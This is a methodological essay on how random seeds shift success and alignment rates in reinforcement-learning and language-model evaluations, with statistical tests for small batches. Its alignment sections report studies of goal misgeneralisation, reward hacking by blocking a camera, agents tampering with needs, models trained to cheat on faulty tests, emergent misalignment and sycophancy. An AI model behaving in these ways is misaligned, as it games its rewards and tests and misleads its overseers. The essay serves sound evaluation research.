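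In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, the spread across seeds differed greatly between tasks. When the agent had to learn to stop after completing an order, five seeds averaged 97% with a standard deviation of 6 points. On the search-filter task, the standard deviation was about 35 points. The researchers estimate that with a standard deviation of 30 points, comparing single runs would make a real 7.7-point gain look like a loss 33% to 44% of the time. With five runs per method, this would still happen about 34% of the time if scores were normally distributed, so detecting a small gain on such a task takes far more seeds or a more stable training method.

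The ratio of gap to spread can mislead when outcomes fall into two clusters. If 20% of MountainCar runs fail, about half of all three-seed batches will contain no failures. Based on the eight successful agents, such a batch would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 31 for all ten agents. The method would look steady and its average precise, so the researcher would see no reason to add seeds. Li and colleagues knew that runs on the task can fail outright, which is a better reason to add seeds than the spread of the first three.

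### Why these cases do not give a rate of reversal

Researchers choose which results to extend and which extensions to publish, and those choices depend on what they find. The share of these cases in which the result changed, about half, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often results from a few seeds will change.

Some of these choices make reversals look more common than they are. A team is more likely to add seeds to a result that already looks unstable, as Li and colleagues did with MountainCar. A reversal can become the main point of a paper, as it did in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, while a confirmation may end up in an appendix, as the five-seed comparison by Sun and colleagues did. Other teams may check their results routinely, find no change and not report it.

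Other choices hide reversals. Kim and colleagues say they wanted the effect of layer order to be real because it would have been easier to promote, and they would have published it if they had stopped at two seeds. When the effect disappeared, they still had other findings to report. A team with only one finding might have abandoned the paper, and a team that never added seeds would not know that anything was wrong. These biases work in opposite directions, and the published cases don't show which is stronger.

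The cases also vary in how well they isolate the effect of seeds. In one, the test screens changed, and in another, ten new runs replaced the original three. Park's extension of the fly-brain experiment isolates it better because only the seeds changed, but it covers only two environments, and Park chose to extend it after seeing the first results.

Tomilin and colleagues come closest to avoiding the selection problem, because they ran 20 seeds on all eight tasks at the easiest difficulty level, regardless of how the first few runs looked. They measured interval width, so their two cases out of eight roughly indicate how often three seeds make a result look too certain, but not how often adding seeds reverses a conclusion. Estimating the reversal rate would require choosing published results without regard to how stable they looked, adding the same number of seeds to each, and reporting every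 outcome.

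## Why alignment rates move differently from success rates

In the worked example, doubling the seeds moved the success rate by 3 points and the alignment rate by 9.5, although the same ten agents produced both. The two rates can easily shift by different amounts, partly because of how agents learn goals and how researchers measure them.

### When training leaves the goal open

Reward pushes every seed towards success, since an agent that often fails can earn more by improving. But if two goals earn the same reward throughout training, nothing pushes different seeds towards the same goal, and more training of the same kind won't change that.

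Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it for the test, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and the mouse that headed for the empty corner is another example of it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

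They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 attempts, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. In both experiments, the behaviour was consistent across several training seeds. An alignment rate can therefore be low but stable across seeds, and adding more will then hardly move it.

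Agreement between a few seeds can also be misleading. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) simplified the maze so that training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes.

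When the choice was between a yellow gem and a red line, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most still moved efficiently. This disagreement would not have appeared in a success rate that counted reaching either object, or in an alignment test that used only the red line.

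The likely explanation is that the agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. In training, an agent can learn to find a yellow line equally well through either channel. Only an agent that relies on the green channel can then detect a green line, and one that relies on the red channel goes for the gem instead. An apparent preference for shape or colour may therefore depend on which channel the agent happened to learn from. With a plain black background and a choice between red and green lines, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference.

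This explanation is incomplete. An agent's preference between the red and green lines explained only 56% of the variance in its preference between the gem and the red line. Agents trained on a purely red line, which is visible in one channel, also split roughly evenly when tested with a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know why, but the seed clearly affected which object an agent pursued.

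If half of all seeds lead to each goal, three seeds will all lead to the same goal a quarter of the time, and five will do so about 6% of the time. Going from five seeds to ten would typically shift the share of aligned runs by 16 points, while the success rate might not move.

Some outcomes are much rarer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. One case in 512 gives a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. They also searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so some agent was likely to stand out. Still, if a type of agent occurs once in 512 seeds on average, a researcher would need about 1,500 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

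### What a clean batch can rule out

Small evaluations often find no misaligned runs at all. To see how much this proves, suppose that a share q of all seeds produces a misaligned agent. The chance that n runs include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none of them misaligned | Upper bound on the share of misaligned runs |
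|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A method that produces misaligned runs on 45% of seeds would still produce five clean runs about one time in 20, so five clean runs give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the misalignment rate. Ten clean runs lower the bound to 26%, which is still too high to show that misaligned runs are rare. Many researchers approximate the bound as 3/n, where n is the number of runs. This works well for 20 runs, where it gives 15%, but for five runs it gives 60% instead of 45%.

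Testing each agent on more episodes doesn't lower this bound. If five agents behaved as intended in all 500 of their combined test episodes, applying the same formula to episodes would give an upper bound of 0.6%. That may be a reasonable bound on how often those five agents misbehave in the test conditions, but the upper bound on the share of seeds that produce a misaligned agent would still be 45%.

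The bound uses only the observed runs, but a researcher may have other reasons to think misaligned runs are rare. For example, the training might include many situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes earn different rewards. Without such a reason, five aligned runs out of five are weak evidence that a method is reliable.

A first batch with no bad runs also makes the expected shift look too small, as it did in the worked example. Suppose that 10% of seeds produce an agent like run 7, which behaves as intended in 5% of episodes, and the rest produce agents that do so in 98.7%. The standard deviation between runs is then 28 points, so the expected shift from five seeds to ten is about 9 points. But 59% of first batches would include no bad run, and the expected shift estimated from any of those would be well under 1 point.

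In 35% of such expansions, all ten runs would be good and the alignment rate would barely move. If exactly one of the ten were bad, the rate would fall by about 9 points if that run was in the new batch and rise by about 9 points if it was in the first batch. Success rates can also move this way, as in MountainCar.

### An agent that fails may have no chance to misbehave

Some kinds of misbehaviour take skill. In the gridworld *Camera Dropbox*, the agent should put a ball in a box while a camera watches. The agent can instead block the camera and score twice, which takes several coordinated steps. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward works.

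In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a training method designed to prevent this. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) makes the agent plan only a short way ahead and rewards it for actions that a more far-sighted overseer approves of. The table compares ordinary training, MONA with an exact overseer, and MONA with a trained model as the overseer.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact overseer | MONA, trained overseer |
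|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | about 88% |

Neither version of MONA hacked its reward, but the agent with the trained overseer usually accomplished nothing. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The agent with the trained overseer had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, which supplied the data for the first two columns. With more training, it might learn the intended behaviour or learn to hack. Its result also comes from a single run, so it can't show how much the success and alignment rates vary between seeds.

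An overall alignment rate combines two groups of episodes:

alignment rate = success rate × alignment among successes + failure rate × alignment among failures

Suppose a method's agents behave as intended in half of their successful episodes, and every failed episode counts as aligned because nothing bad happened. If the agents succeed 80% of the time, the alignment rate is 60%. If a new batch of weaker agents succeeds only 40% of the time, the alignment rate rises to 80%, even though the agents still behave as intended in only half of their successful episodes.

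Researchers should therefore report alignment both overall and among successes. In *Camera Dropbox*, where hacking also scores, "success" has to mean getting the ball into a box, with or without hacking. By that definition, the alignment rate among successes is 8% for ordinary training and 100% for both versions of MONA. But with the trained overseer, only about 12 in every 100 attempts succeeded. Seeing no hacking in 12 independent attempts would leave an upper bound of 22% on the hacking rate, so researchers should report the number of successes next to the alignment rate.

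Comparing two methods by their alignment rate among successes can mean comparing them on different mazes, because an agent may succeed mainly on easy ones. The rate is also very noisy for an agent that seldom succeeds. Averaging the rate over runs gives such an agent as much weight as any other, while pooling all successful episodes gives more weight to agents that succeed more often. If researchers report four counts for each run (aligned and misaligned successes, aligned and misaligned failures), readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

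Incompetence can also look like misalignment. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained gridworld agents with an extra reward for relieving simulated needs, then gave them an action that reset those needs directly. Without this action, 71 of 80 runs learned to unlock a door and reach the goal, compared with only 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer labelled an agent a "tamperer" if it used the action at least once per episode and a "tamper-looper" if it used it more than five times.

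Most of these agents learned little, and their choices stayed close to random. An agent choosing at random among seven actions would press the reset about 91 times in a full 640-step episode, easily enough to count as a tamper-looper. Metoyer also calculated that the strategy that earns the most reward uses the reset once or twice and still solves the task, so an agent that followed it would count as a tamperer. A useful check is to calculate the same alignment measure for an agent that acts at random.

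Another way to separate competence from alignment is to test the same agent when the intended goal is clear. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models software and research tasks with either complete or partial instructions, to test whether a model would work out the missing requirements from the project, an ability they call outcome alignment. At its first submission, GPT-5.6-Sol met 88.8% of the requirements with complete instructions and 48.8% with partial ones, a loss of 40 points. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B lost only 0.9 points because it met just 2.2% even with complete instructions, so judging by the loss alone would make the weakest models look the most aligned.

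### Pass marks and judges

A fully aligned agent may score below 100%. In the colour-and-shape maze, agents heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time because it lay on their path. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore counted choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference. A pass mark of 90% would have failed agents that were doing what the researchers wanted. The rate of accidental contact depends on the maze, so a pass mark from one environment may not suit another.

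Verdicts also change easily for agents that score near the pass mark, as happened when Reveron-Fonseca replayed saved agents. Run 7 gets the same verdict under any reasonable pass mark.

A language model judge can give consistent scores without being right. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had a model score 100 responses for alignment from 0 to 10. When it scored them three times at its most predictable setting, 94% of the responses got the same score every time. But a second model's scores differed from the first's by an average of 2.27 points. The two models' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.63, below the usual minimum of 0.667. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

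Human judges can disagree as well. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) asked two people to sort 120 pieces of a model's reasoning into five categories or "no clear type". The two chose the same label only 38% of the time, and Mendi and Bent conclude that people can't apply the categories reliably. When that happens, a better judge won't help until the researchers write a clearer criterion.

The judge's errors have a large effect on the measured alignment rate when misalignment is rare. Suppose agents behave as intended in 99% of episodes, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of aligned episodes and misses 10% of misaligned ones. The measured alignment rate will be 97.1%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged episodes will be false alarms. Switching to a judge that wrongly flags 4% of aligned episodes would lower the rate by another 2 points, even with no change in the agents. That drop is five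 times the shift expected from the first five runs in the worked example.

The same judge should therefore score both batches. If the original judge is no longer available, the new one can rescore the saved episodes from the first batch. There are usually few flagged episodes, so it also helps to have a person check a sample of them, along with some that the judge passed.

The choice of cut-off doesn't always matter. Schreiber and Goldstein compared average alignment scores with the share of responses scoring below 3, and the two measures led to the same conclusion for all 23 combinations of model and seed. After correction for the number of tests, the conclusions matched for 22.

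### Language models, run by run

Schreiber and Goldstein studied emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the copies' alignment scores. They repeated this with a second seed for 11 of the 12 open models. Only two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one seed.

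| Drop in alignment score (0 to 10 scale) | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

The study would have found the effect in 2 of 12 models using only seed 100, and in 5 of 11 using only seed 200. The seeds disagree less than these counts imply, because alignment dropped with both seeds in all three models where the findings differed. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, narrowly missed the 5% threshold with seed 100.

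The p-values come from 720 responses per trained model, so they compare particular trained copies, not the training that produced them.

Requiring an effect on every seed also becomes stricter as seeds are added. If 70% of runs show a significant effect, two runs will both show it 49% of the time, but five will all show it only 17% of the time. The share of models with a "consistent" effect would fall even if the models stayed the same. Reporting the size of the effect in each run and the average over runs avoids this problem.

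Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the reinforcement learning itself. They trained a language model on programming problems with faulty tests, so that it learned to pass the tests by cheating, and then measured misalignment on other tasks. In four runs, they first trained the model on documents that described such cheating as acceptable, hoping to prevent the misbehaviour from spreading. It spread more in these runs, which had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, than in the five runs without the documents, which had scores of 0.25 to 0.36.

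By the end of training, the agents in both groups were cheating almost 100% of the time, so measuring what the training rewarded would have shown almost no difference between the groups. Misalignment rose at about the time an agent learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where the agent never learned to. Average misalignment across seeds therefore depends partly on how many agents learned to cheat.

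Jose and Stastny compared the groups using one score per run and got p = 0.008. That is the smallest value possible with nine runs, because there are only 126 ways to divide them into groups of four and five. It is good evidence that the documents made things worse for this model and these tasks, but the size of the effect is less certain. Jose and Stastny pooled test samples across runs to calculate the error bars in their main chart, and they warn that such bars can understate the variation between runs. An appendix shows the individual runs.

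An effect can even change direction between seeds. Mendi and Bent trained a model to decide when to join a conversation, and measured how much the content of its written reasoning influenced the decision. This influence matters for oversight, because reasoning that doesn't affect a model's behaviour is a poor guide to it, but it isn't a measure of misbehaviour. The table shows the results for three training runs that rewarded accurate decisions, and three that also rewarded the model for depending on its reasoning.

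| Influence of reasoning | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Added reward for depending on reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

All six results are statistically significant when the test examples are treated as the sample. When the training runs are the sample, the 95% interval for the accuracy reward's average effect is −0.20 to +0.26, so even the direction of the effect is unknown. A researcher with only the second run of each kind would conclude that the added reward worked very well, while one with only the third runs would suspect that it made things worse. Mendi and Bent treat the training runs as the sample and conclude that the two rewards are indistinguishable.

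The direction of change also varied in a larger study of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained models to misbehave in specific ways, then tested whether consistency training reduced the misbehaviour. They used five seeds for models of up to 20 billion parameters and one for the largest. For sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, misalignment usually rose, but it fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the training method. These runs cover several models, so the seed may not be the only reason they differ.

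Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the first stage failed to produce misalignment, which makes sense because those runs had nothing to reduce. But this also selects runs that scored high on misalignment at the first measurement, some of them partly by luck, so regression to the mean would make consistency training look slightly more helpful than it is. Regression to the mean can't explain the rise in sycophancy, because it would lower the scores.

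Alignment measurements can also be stable. Liu and colleagues repeated their entire evaluation three times for two of their models. The scores had standard deviations of up to 4.3 points, much smaller than the differences of 15.7 to 40.5 points that supported their conclusions. No conclusion changed. But they tested the same finished models each time, so this shows only that test noise was small.

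### One bad run in ten

In the worked example, the alignment rate falls from 98.8% to 89.3% almost entirely because of run 7. The other nine runs average 98.7%. The median over all ten runs is 98.5%, which is steadier than the average but doesn't reflect run 7's low rate at all.

Competence doesn't explain the fall in alignment. Run 7 succeeded in 90 of its 100 episodes but met the alignment criterion in only 5, so at least 85 of its successes were misaligned. The table doesn't show which episodes were both successful and aligned, but it implies that between 98.6% and 100% of successes were aligned in the first batch, and between 87.4% and 89.5% over all ten runs. Alignment among successes therefore fell by roughly as much as the overall alignment rate.

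None of the five runs in the first batch produced a misaligned agent, and one of the five in the new batch did. This is no evidence that the system changed between batches. If exactly one of ten seeds produces a misaligned agent and the seeds are in arbitrary order, that seed is as likely to be in the second five as in the first.

But run 7 does overturn the claim that the method is reliably aligned, because a single misaligned run shows that the method can produce one, however many good runs came before it. Before counting run 7 against the method, the researcher should replay the saved agent and inspect some episodes, in case the test or the criterion is at fault. Retraining from the same seed would also help to show whether something went wrong during that run.

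The method's failure rate is still very uncertain. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Metoyer used for counts of seeds, extends the calculation for clean batches to batches with misaligned runs. For one misaligned run in ten, the 95% interval is 0.3% to 45%, so misaligned agents could be rare or almost as common as aligned ones.

Reporting "nine runs between 97% and 100%, and one at 5%" is more useful than reporting only the average of 89.3%, which describes none of the ten agents. Ten agents that each misbehave in about 11% of episodes would have the same average but need a different response. Testing those agents for a few episodes would often miss the problem, and choosing another seed wouldn't solve it. An agent like run 7 misbehaves in nearly every episode, so even a short test of each new agent would catch it, provided the test separates the intended goal from its substitutes.

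## Deciding whether a shift is noise or a real change

In the worked example, the fall in success from 84% to 78% is harder to judge than the fall in alignment, because no single run caused it. A researcher should check the setup first, then look at the individual runs, and then do a statistical test. Testing too early can lead the researcher to attribute a small p-value to training when a new software library caused the gap.

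### Check that only the seeds differ

| What might have changed | How to check |
|---|---|
| Code, settings, libraries or hardware | Retrain an original seed and compare the two agents |
| Test maps, episode length or other test conditions | Replay the first batch's saved agents in the current test |
| Choice of checkpoint | Apply the same written rule to both batches |
| Judge | Have the current judge rescore saved episodes from the first batch |

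A change of implementation can affect scores more than a change of seeds. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of one training algorithm, TRPO, on a simulated running task with nominally the same settings. The average scores over five seeds were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who switched implementations between batches could easily mistake such a gap for a seed effect.

Test settings, such as the episode cut-off, are easier to overlook. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm on the MountainCar problem with episodes cut off after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. With short cut-offs, the average score was much better and scores varied far less between runs, because a stuck agent had less time to lose points.

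Even server load can change a result. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested an untrained language model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, always taking its top-rated answer. Between the two tests, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when the server handled 64 requests at once, compared with only 4 when it handled one at a time.

When the batches are weeks apart, the safest check is to repeat an earlier condition alongside the new agents. Cowling found that robot controllers trained on untrimmed demonstrations almost never started moving, while those trained on trimmed ones usually did. The tests were on different days, so Cowling retrained a controller on the untrimmed demonstrations and tested it alongside the others. It failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts, which is good evidence that the robot and its surroundings hadn't changed.

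If a check fails, more seeds won't help. The researcher can rerun the original seeds under the current set-up, or report the new batch as a result for a different set-up.

### Compare separate batches and plot every run

The right comparison is between the new batch and the first batch. If the number of runs has doubled, half of the pooled runs come from the first batch, but standard tests assume that the groups being compared share no runs. With five runs per batch, a t-test of all ten runs against the first five would require a gap between the batches about 60% larger than a t-test of the new five against the first five, so it would miss most real changes.

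Before doing any statistical test, the researcher should plot the score of every run. The lecture slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning* recommend plotting all the learning curves when there are fewer than ten, and a dot for each run's final score is just as useful.

An average can hide separate groups in the data. When Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on MountainCar, the average score was about −425, but the most common score was about −450 and a smaller group scored about −250. A small change in the size of that group would move the average, even if the typical score in each group stayed the same.

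If the plot shows that all the new runs are a little lower, a change in the set-up is plausible. If it shows one run far below the rest, the researcher should inspect that agent. A t-test can be misleading in the second case, because an extreme run increases the estimated spread as well as the difference in means. In the worked example, a t-test on the alignment rates gives p = 0.37, although run 7 is obviously different from the others.

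### Choose a test

Four tests suit small evaluations, and all of them assume independent runs. The following table lists their other main assumptions and the smallest p-value each can give with five runs per batch.

| Test | What it compares | Main assumption | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | Average score per run | If nothing changed, the batch labels are arbitrary | 0.008 |
| Welch's t-test | Average score per run | Averages are roughly bell-shaped | No fixed minimum |
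| Fisher's exact test | Number of runs that pass | The pass mark was set in advance | 0.008 |
| Beta-binomial model | Successful episodes in each run | Runs' long-run rates follow a beta distribution | No fixed minimum |

A **permutation test** relabels the runs, as AdaStop does. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten scores to call the first batch, and the p-value is the share of them that give a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. If every run in one batch beats every run in the other, only the original labelling and the one that swaps the two batches give a gap that large, so p = 2/252, or about 0.008.

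The smallest p-value a permutation test can give is higher for smaller batches. It is 0.029 for two batches of four runs and 0.10 for two batches of three, so a test on two batches of three can never be significant at the 5% level. When two added runs are compared with an original five, the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) advises against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per group, because its version of the test gave too many false positives in very small samples. That version drew random relabellings instead of listing them all. A test that uses every relabelling keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, provided that both batches come from the same process. Two different algorithms can fail this condition even when their averages are equal,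 because their spreads may differ. In seed expansion, the condition is not a problem because it is the hypothesis being tested.

**Welch's t-test.** This divides the gap between the averages by its standard error:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the batches' standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of runs. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's t-test allows the batches to have different spreads. It also gives a confidence interval for the gap, which is often more informative than the p-value. The p-value can be arbitrarily small if the runs within each batch happen to have nearly the same result, so a tiny p-value from five runs per batch deserves some suspicion.

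**Fisher's exact test** suits per-run verdicts, such as whether each agent completed at least 80% of its episodes. With five runs per batch, five passes against none gives p = 0.008, five against one gives 0.048, and five against two gives 0.17. In small batches, the test therefore detects only drastic changes. Applying it to all 500 episodes in each batch would wrongly treat episodes from the same run as independent, an error called pseudoreplication.

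**Beta-binomial model.** This uses the episode counts but lets each run have its own long-run success rate. If the average rate is μ and each run has m episodes, the variance of a run's measured rate is:

variance = μ(1 − μ)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The number ρ measures how similar episodes from the same run are. If ρ is zero, all episodes are effectively independent. The factor in square brackets corresponds to the ratio Cowling used to compare the spread of robot results with that of coin flips. This factor is 7.3 for the success data in the worked example, so the 500 episodes in each batch give about as much information as 68 independent episodes.

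The beta-binomial model is mainly useful when runs have very different numbers of episodes. With equal numbers, it gives nearly the same answer as a t-test on the runs' rates. Software usually calculates the model's p-value with a large-sample approximation. With ten runs in total, this approximation would produce false positives about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

For most small evaluations, a permutation test for the p-value and Welch's method for the interval are a sensible default. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs, is a poor choice. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer found in simulations that it gave far too many false positives in small samples, and they advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs per group.

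### Allow for testing two rates

Testing both success and alignment raises the chance of a false positive. If the two tests were independent and each used a 5% threshold, at least one would give a false positive 9.75% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test needs a p-value below 0.025.

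Holm's method is slightly less strict and controls false positives equally well. The smaller p-value must be at or below 0.025. If it is, the other only needs to be at or below 0.05.

The correction matters more when p-values can take only a few values. With five runs per batch, a permutation test can still meet the 0.025 threshold, but Fisher's test can meet it only if every run passes in one batch and every run fails in the other. With four runs per batch, neither test can meet it.

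### Work out what the gap means

A gap between batches can have three explanations, and a p-value alone can't choose between them.

Sampling noise is the scatter of runs around an unchanged average. When a shift is only noise, the pooled mean typically moves by about as much as the expected-shift formula predicts, and the batches overlap on the plot. The pooled rate is then a better estimate of that average than the first rate was.

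The new runs can also include a kind of outcome that the first batch missed. Patterson and colleagues describe an agent for a task called PuddleWorld that fails badly in about 5% of runs. About 60% of the time, a batch of ten runs includes no failures, which makes the agent look better and steadier than it is. Someone who doubled ten runs to twenty would see the first failure in the new batch about 24% of the time, even though the system, as with run 7, had not changed.

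The remaining possibility is that the system or the protocol really did change, for example through a library update that slows learning. The seeds can't cause such a change because they are arbitrary labels. If only the seeds differ, both batches come from the same process. A significant result therefore means either that the difference arose by chance or that the earlier checks missed something.

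How strongly a significant gap suggests a real change depends on how common hidden changes are. Suppose that 10 of every 100 seed expansions involve a hidden change that lowers success by 10 percentage points, and that the standard deviation between runs is also 10 points. With five runs per batch and a 5% threshold, about three of those 10 changes would give a significant result, but so would four or five of the 90 unchanged expansions, so most significant results would be false alarms. A significant gap is therefore a reason to replay the saved agents and retrain on some of the original seeds, but it is not yet a finding about the method.

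If the first batch was chosen for its high score, regression towards the mean makes a fall likely even if nothing changed, so the usual p-value doesn't apply.

### When the answer is "undecided"

A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed. If the true success rate falls by 10 points and the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, a t-test comparing two sets of five runs would miss the fall 71% of the time. With the stricter threshold for testing two rates, the test would miss it about 81% of the time.

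The chance of detecting the change rises to 56% with ten runs per batch and 81% with 17. With five runs per batch, the chance is 79% for a 20-point change but only 11% for a 5-point change.

The researcher should therefore have three possible verdicts. They can report a change if the corrected test is significant and the follow-up checks support it. They can report no important change only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a margin set in advance. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

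Many five-seed expansions will leave it unclear whether the two batches differ. Often no decision depends on this, but if one does, the researcher needs a new plan with more runs, some of which may have to use the old set-up to enlarge the first batch.

### Ten identical runs that looked like two methods

Henderson and colleagues gave the best-known warning about five-seed comparisons. They took ten runs of TRPO on the simulated running task that differed only in their random seeds, split them into two groups of five, and reported t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups.

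These two numbers can't come from a single ordinary t-test, because with five runs in each group, t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002. The paper describes the calculation as an average two-sample t-test "across entire training distribution", so the figures may be averages of tests at many points along the learning curves. An average of t-values doesn't follow the t distribution, and an average of p-values is not a p-value.

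Any test over whole learning curves also has to account for correlation between neighbouring points, because they measure almost the same agent. Suppose someone records 100 points per run, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.9. Together they are worth about 1.1 independent points. Treating them as 100 independent observations would make the t-statistic about 9.5 times too large.

A sounder method is to reduce each run's curve to one number, such as its average score over training. The researcher can also find the largest gap between the two average curves and recalculate it for all 252 labellings. Each relabelling moves a run's whole curve, so the correlation between its points does not invalidate the test.

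The split was also less surprising than p = 0.0016 suggests. According to the paper's supplement, the runs were divided into groups at random, so even the most lopsided of the 126 possible divisions had a 0.8% chance of occurring. The supplement reports the same exercise for two algorithms on two tasks each, for a total of four comparisons. If the set-ups being compared are identical, four comparisons will produce at least one significant difference at the 5% level about 19% of the time.

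The experiment still shows that two five-run averages of the same configuration can look like two different methods, which can mislead anyone who judges by eye. It doesn't show how often this happens. Nor does it show that t-tests fail on reinforcement-learning scores, since even a valid test at the 5% level gives a false positive for about one in 20 pairs of identical methods.

In 2018, Colas and colleagues measured more directly how often tests find a difference where none exists. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, Welch's test found one slightly more than 5% of the time and the bootstrap about 10%. The runs seemed to form two clusters, which may explain why Welch's test slightly exceeded 5%.

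### Separating the seed from the test set

*Phantom Gains* is a good example of checking the protocol before attributing a shift to the seeds. Xu and colleagues trained a language model on its own solutions to mathematics problems. One method, STaR, kept the solutions with correct answers. Another kept the solutions that agreed with the model's most common answer. For each trained model, they divided the number of problems it could no longer solve by the number it had newly learned to solve. A ratio above 1 means the model lost more problems than it gained.

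In one evaluation, the first seed was tested on 1,163 problems and two later seeds on only 175 of them. The majority-vote method's ratio was 0.61 on the first seed and 1.53 and 1.33 on the later two, which reversed the conclusion. But both the seed and the test set had changed, so either could have caused the reversal. Because the results for each problem had been saved, the first seed could be rescored on the same 175 problems without running the model again.

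| Ratio of problems lost to gained | Seed 0, 1,163 problems | Seed 0, 175 problems | Seed 1, 175 problems | Seed 2, 175 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.53 | 1.33 |

Changing the test set moved the majority-vote ratio by 0.06, while changing the seed moved it by 0.8 to 1.0. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the reversal to the seed rather than the test set.

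Test noise can't explain the shift either. The majority-vote model lost 11 of the 175 problems with the first seed and 29 with the second. When an untrained model was tested twice on the full set, its result changed on only 0.8% of problems, which is equivalent to one or two in 175.

The result does not establish that majority voting is worse than STaR. Pooling the two later seeds and treating each problem as an observation gives p = 0.0076 for the difference. Xu and colleagues calculated this figure but did not rely on it, because three seeds are too few to support pooling. They were right to be cautious, since a permutation test on the six ratios, which treats each run as an observation, gives p = 0.30. With three runs per method, that test cannot give a p-value below 0.10.

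Xu and colleagues also had a false alarm about alignment. In a test with ten prompts, self-training appeared to make the model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. They then tested the same saved models three times and measured falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point fall was statistically significant on its own. Since the models were identical each time, the differences between the three results came entirely from the test. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any real change is smaller than about 11 points, so the verdict is undecided.

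### The verdict on the example's success rate

In the worked example, the researcher changed nothing but the seeds, so the set-up passes the first check. Sorting the runs in each batch by success rate makes them easy to compare:

| | Lowest | | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| New batch | 60% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

The new runs are slightly lower throughout, but the batches overlap almost completely and no run stands apart from the rest.

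In the permutation test, 124 of the 252 labellings give a gap of at least 6 points, so p = 0.49. Welch's test gives t = 0.89 and p = 0.40. With a pass mark of 80%, the number of passes falls from four to three, and Fisher's test gives p = 1. None of these results is close to significant, with or without a correction for testing two rates.

Treating all the episodes as independent would have led the researcher to report a decline without good evidence for it. The first batch had 420 successes in 500 episodes and the new one had 390, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 under that assumption.

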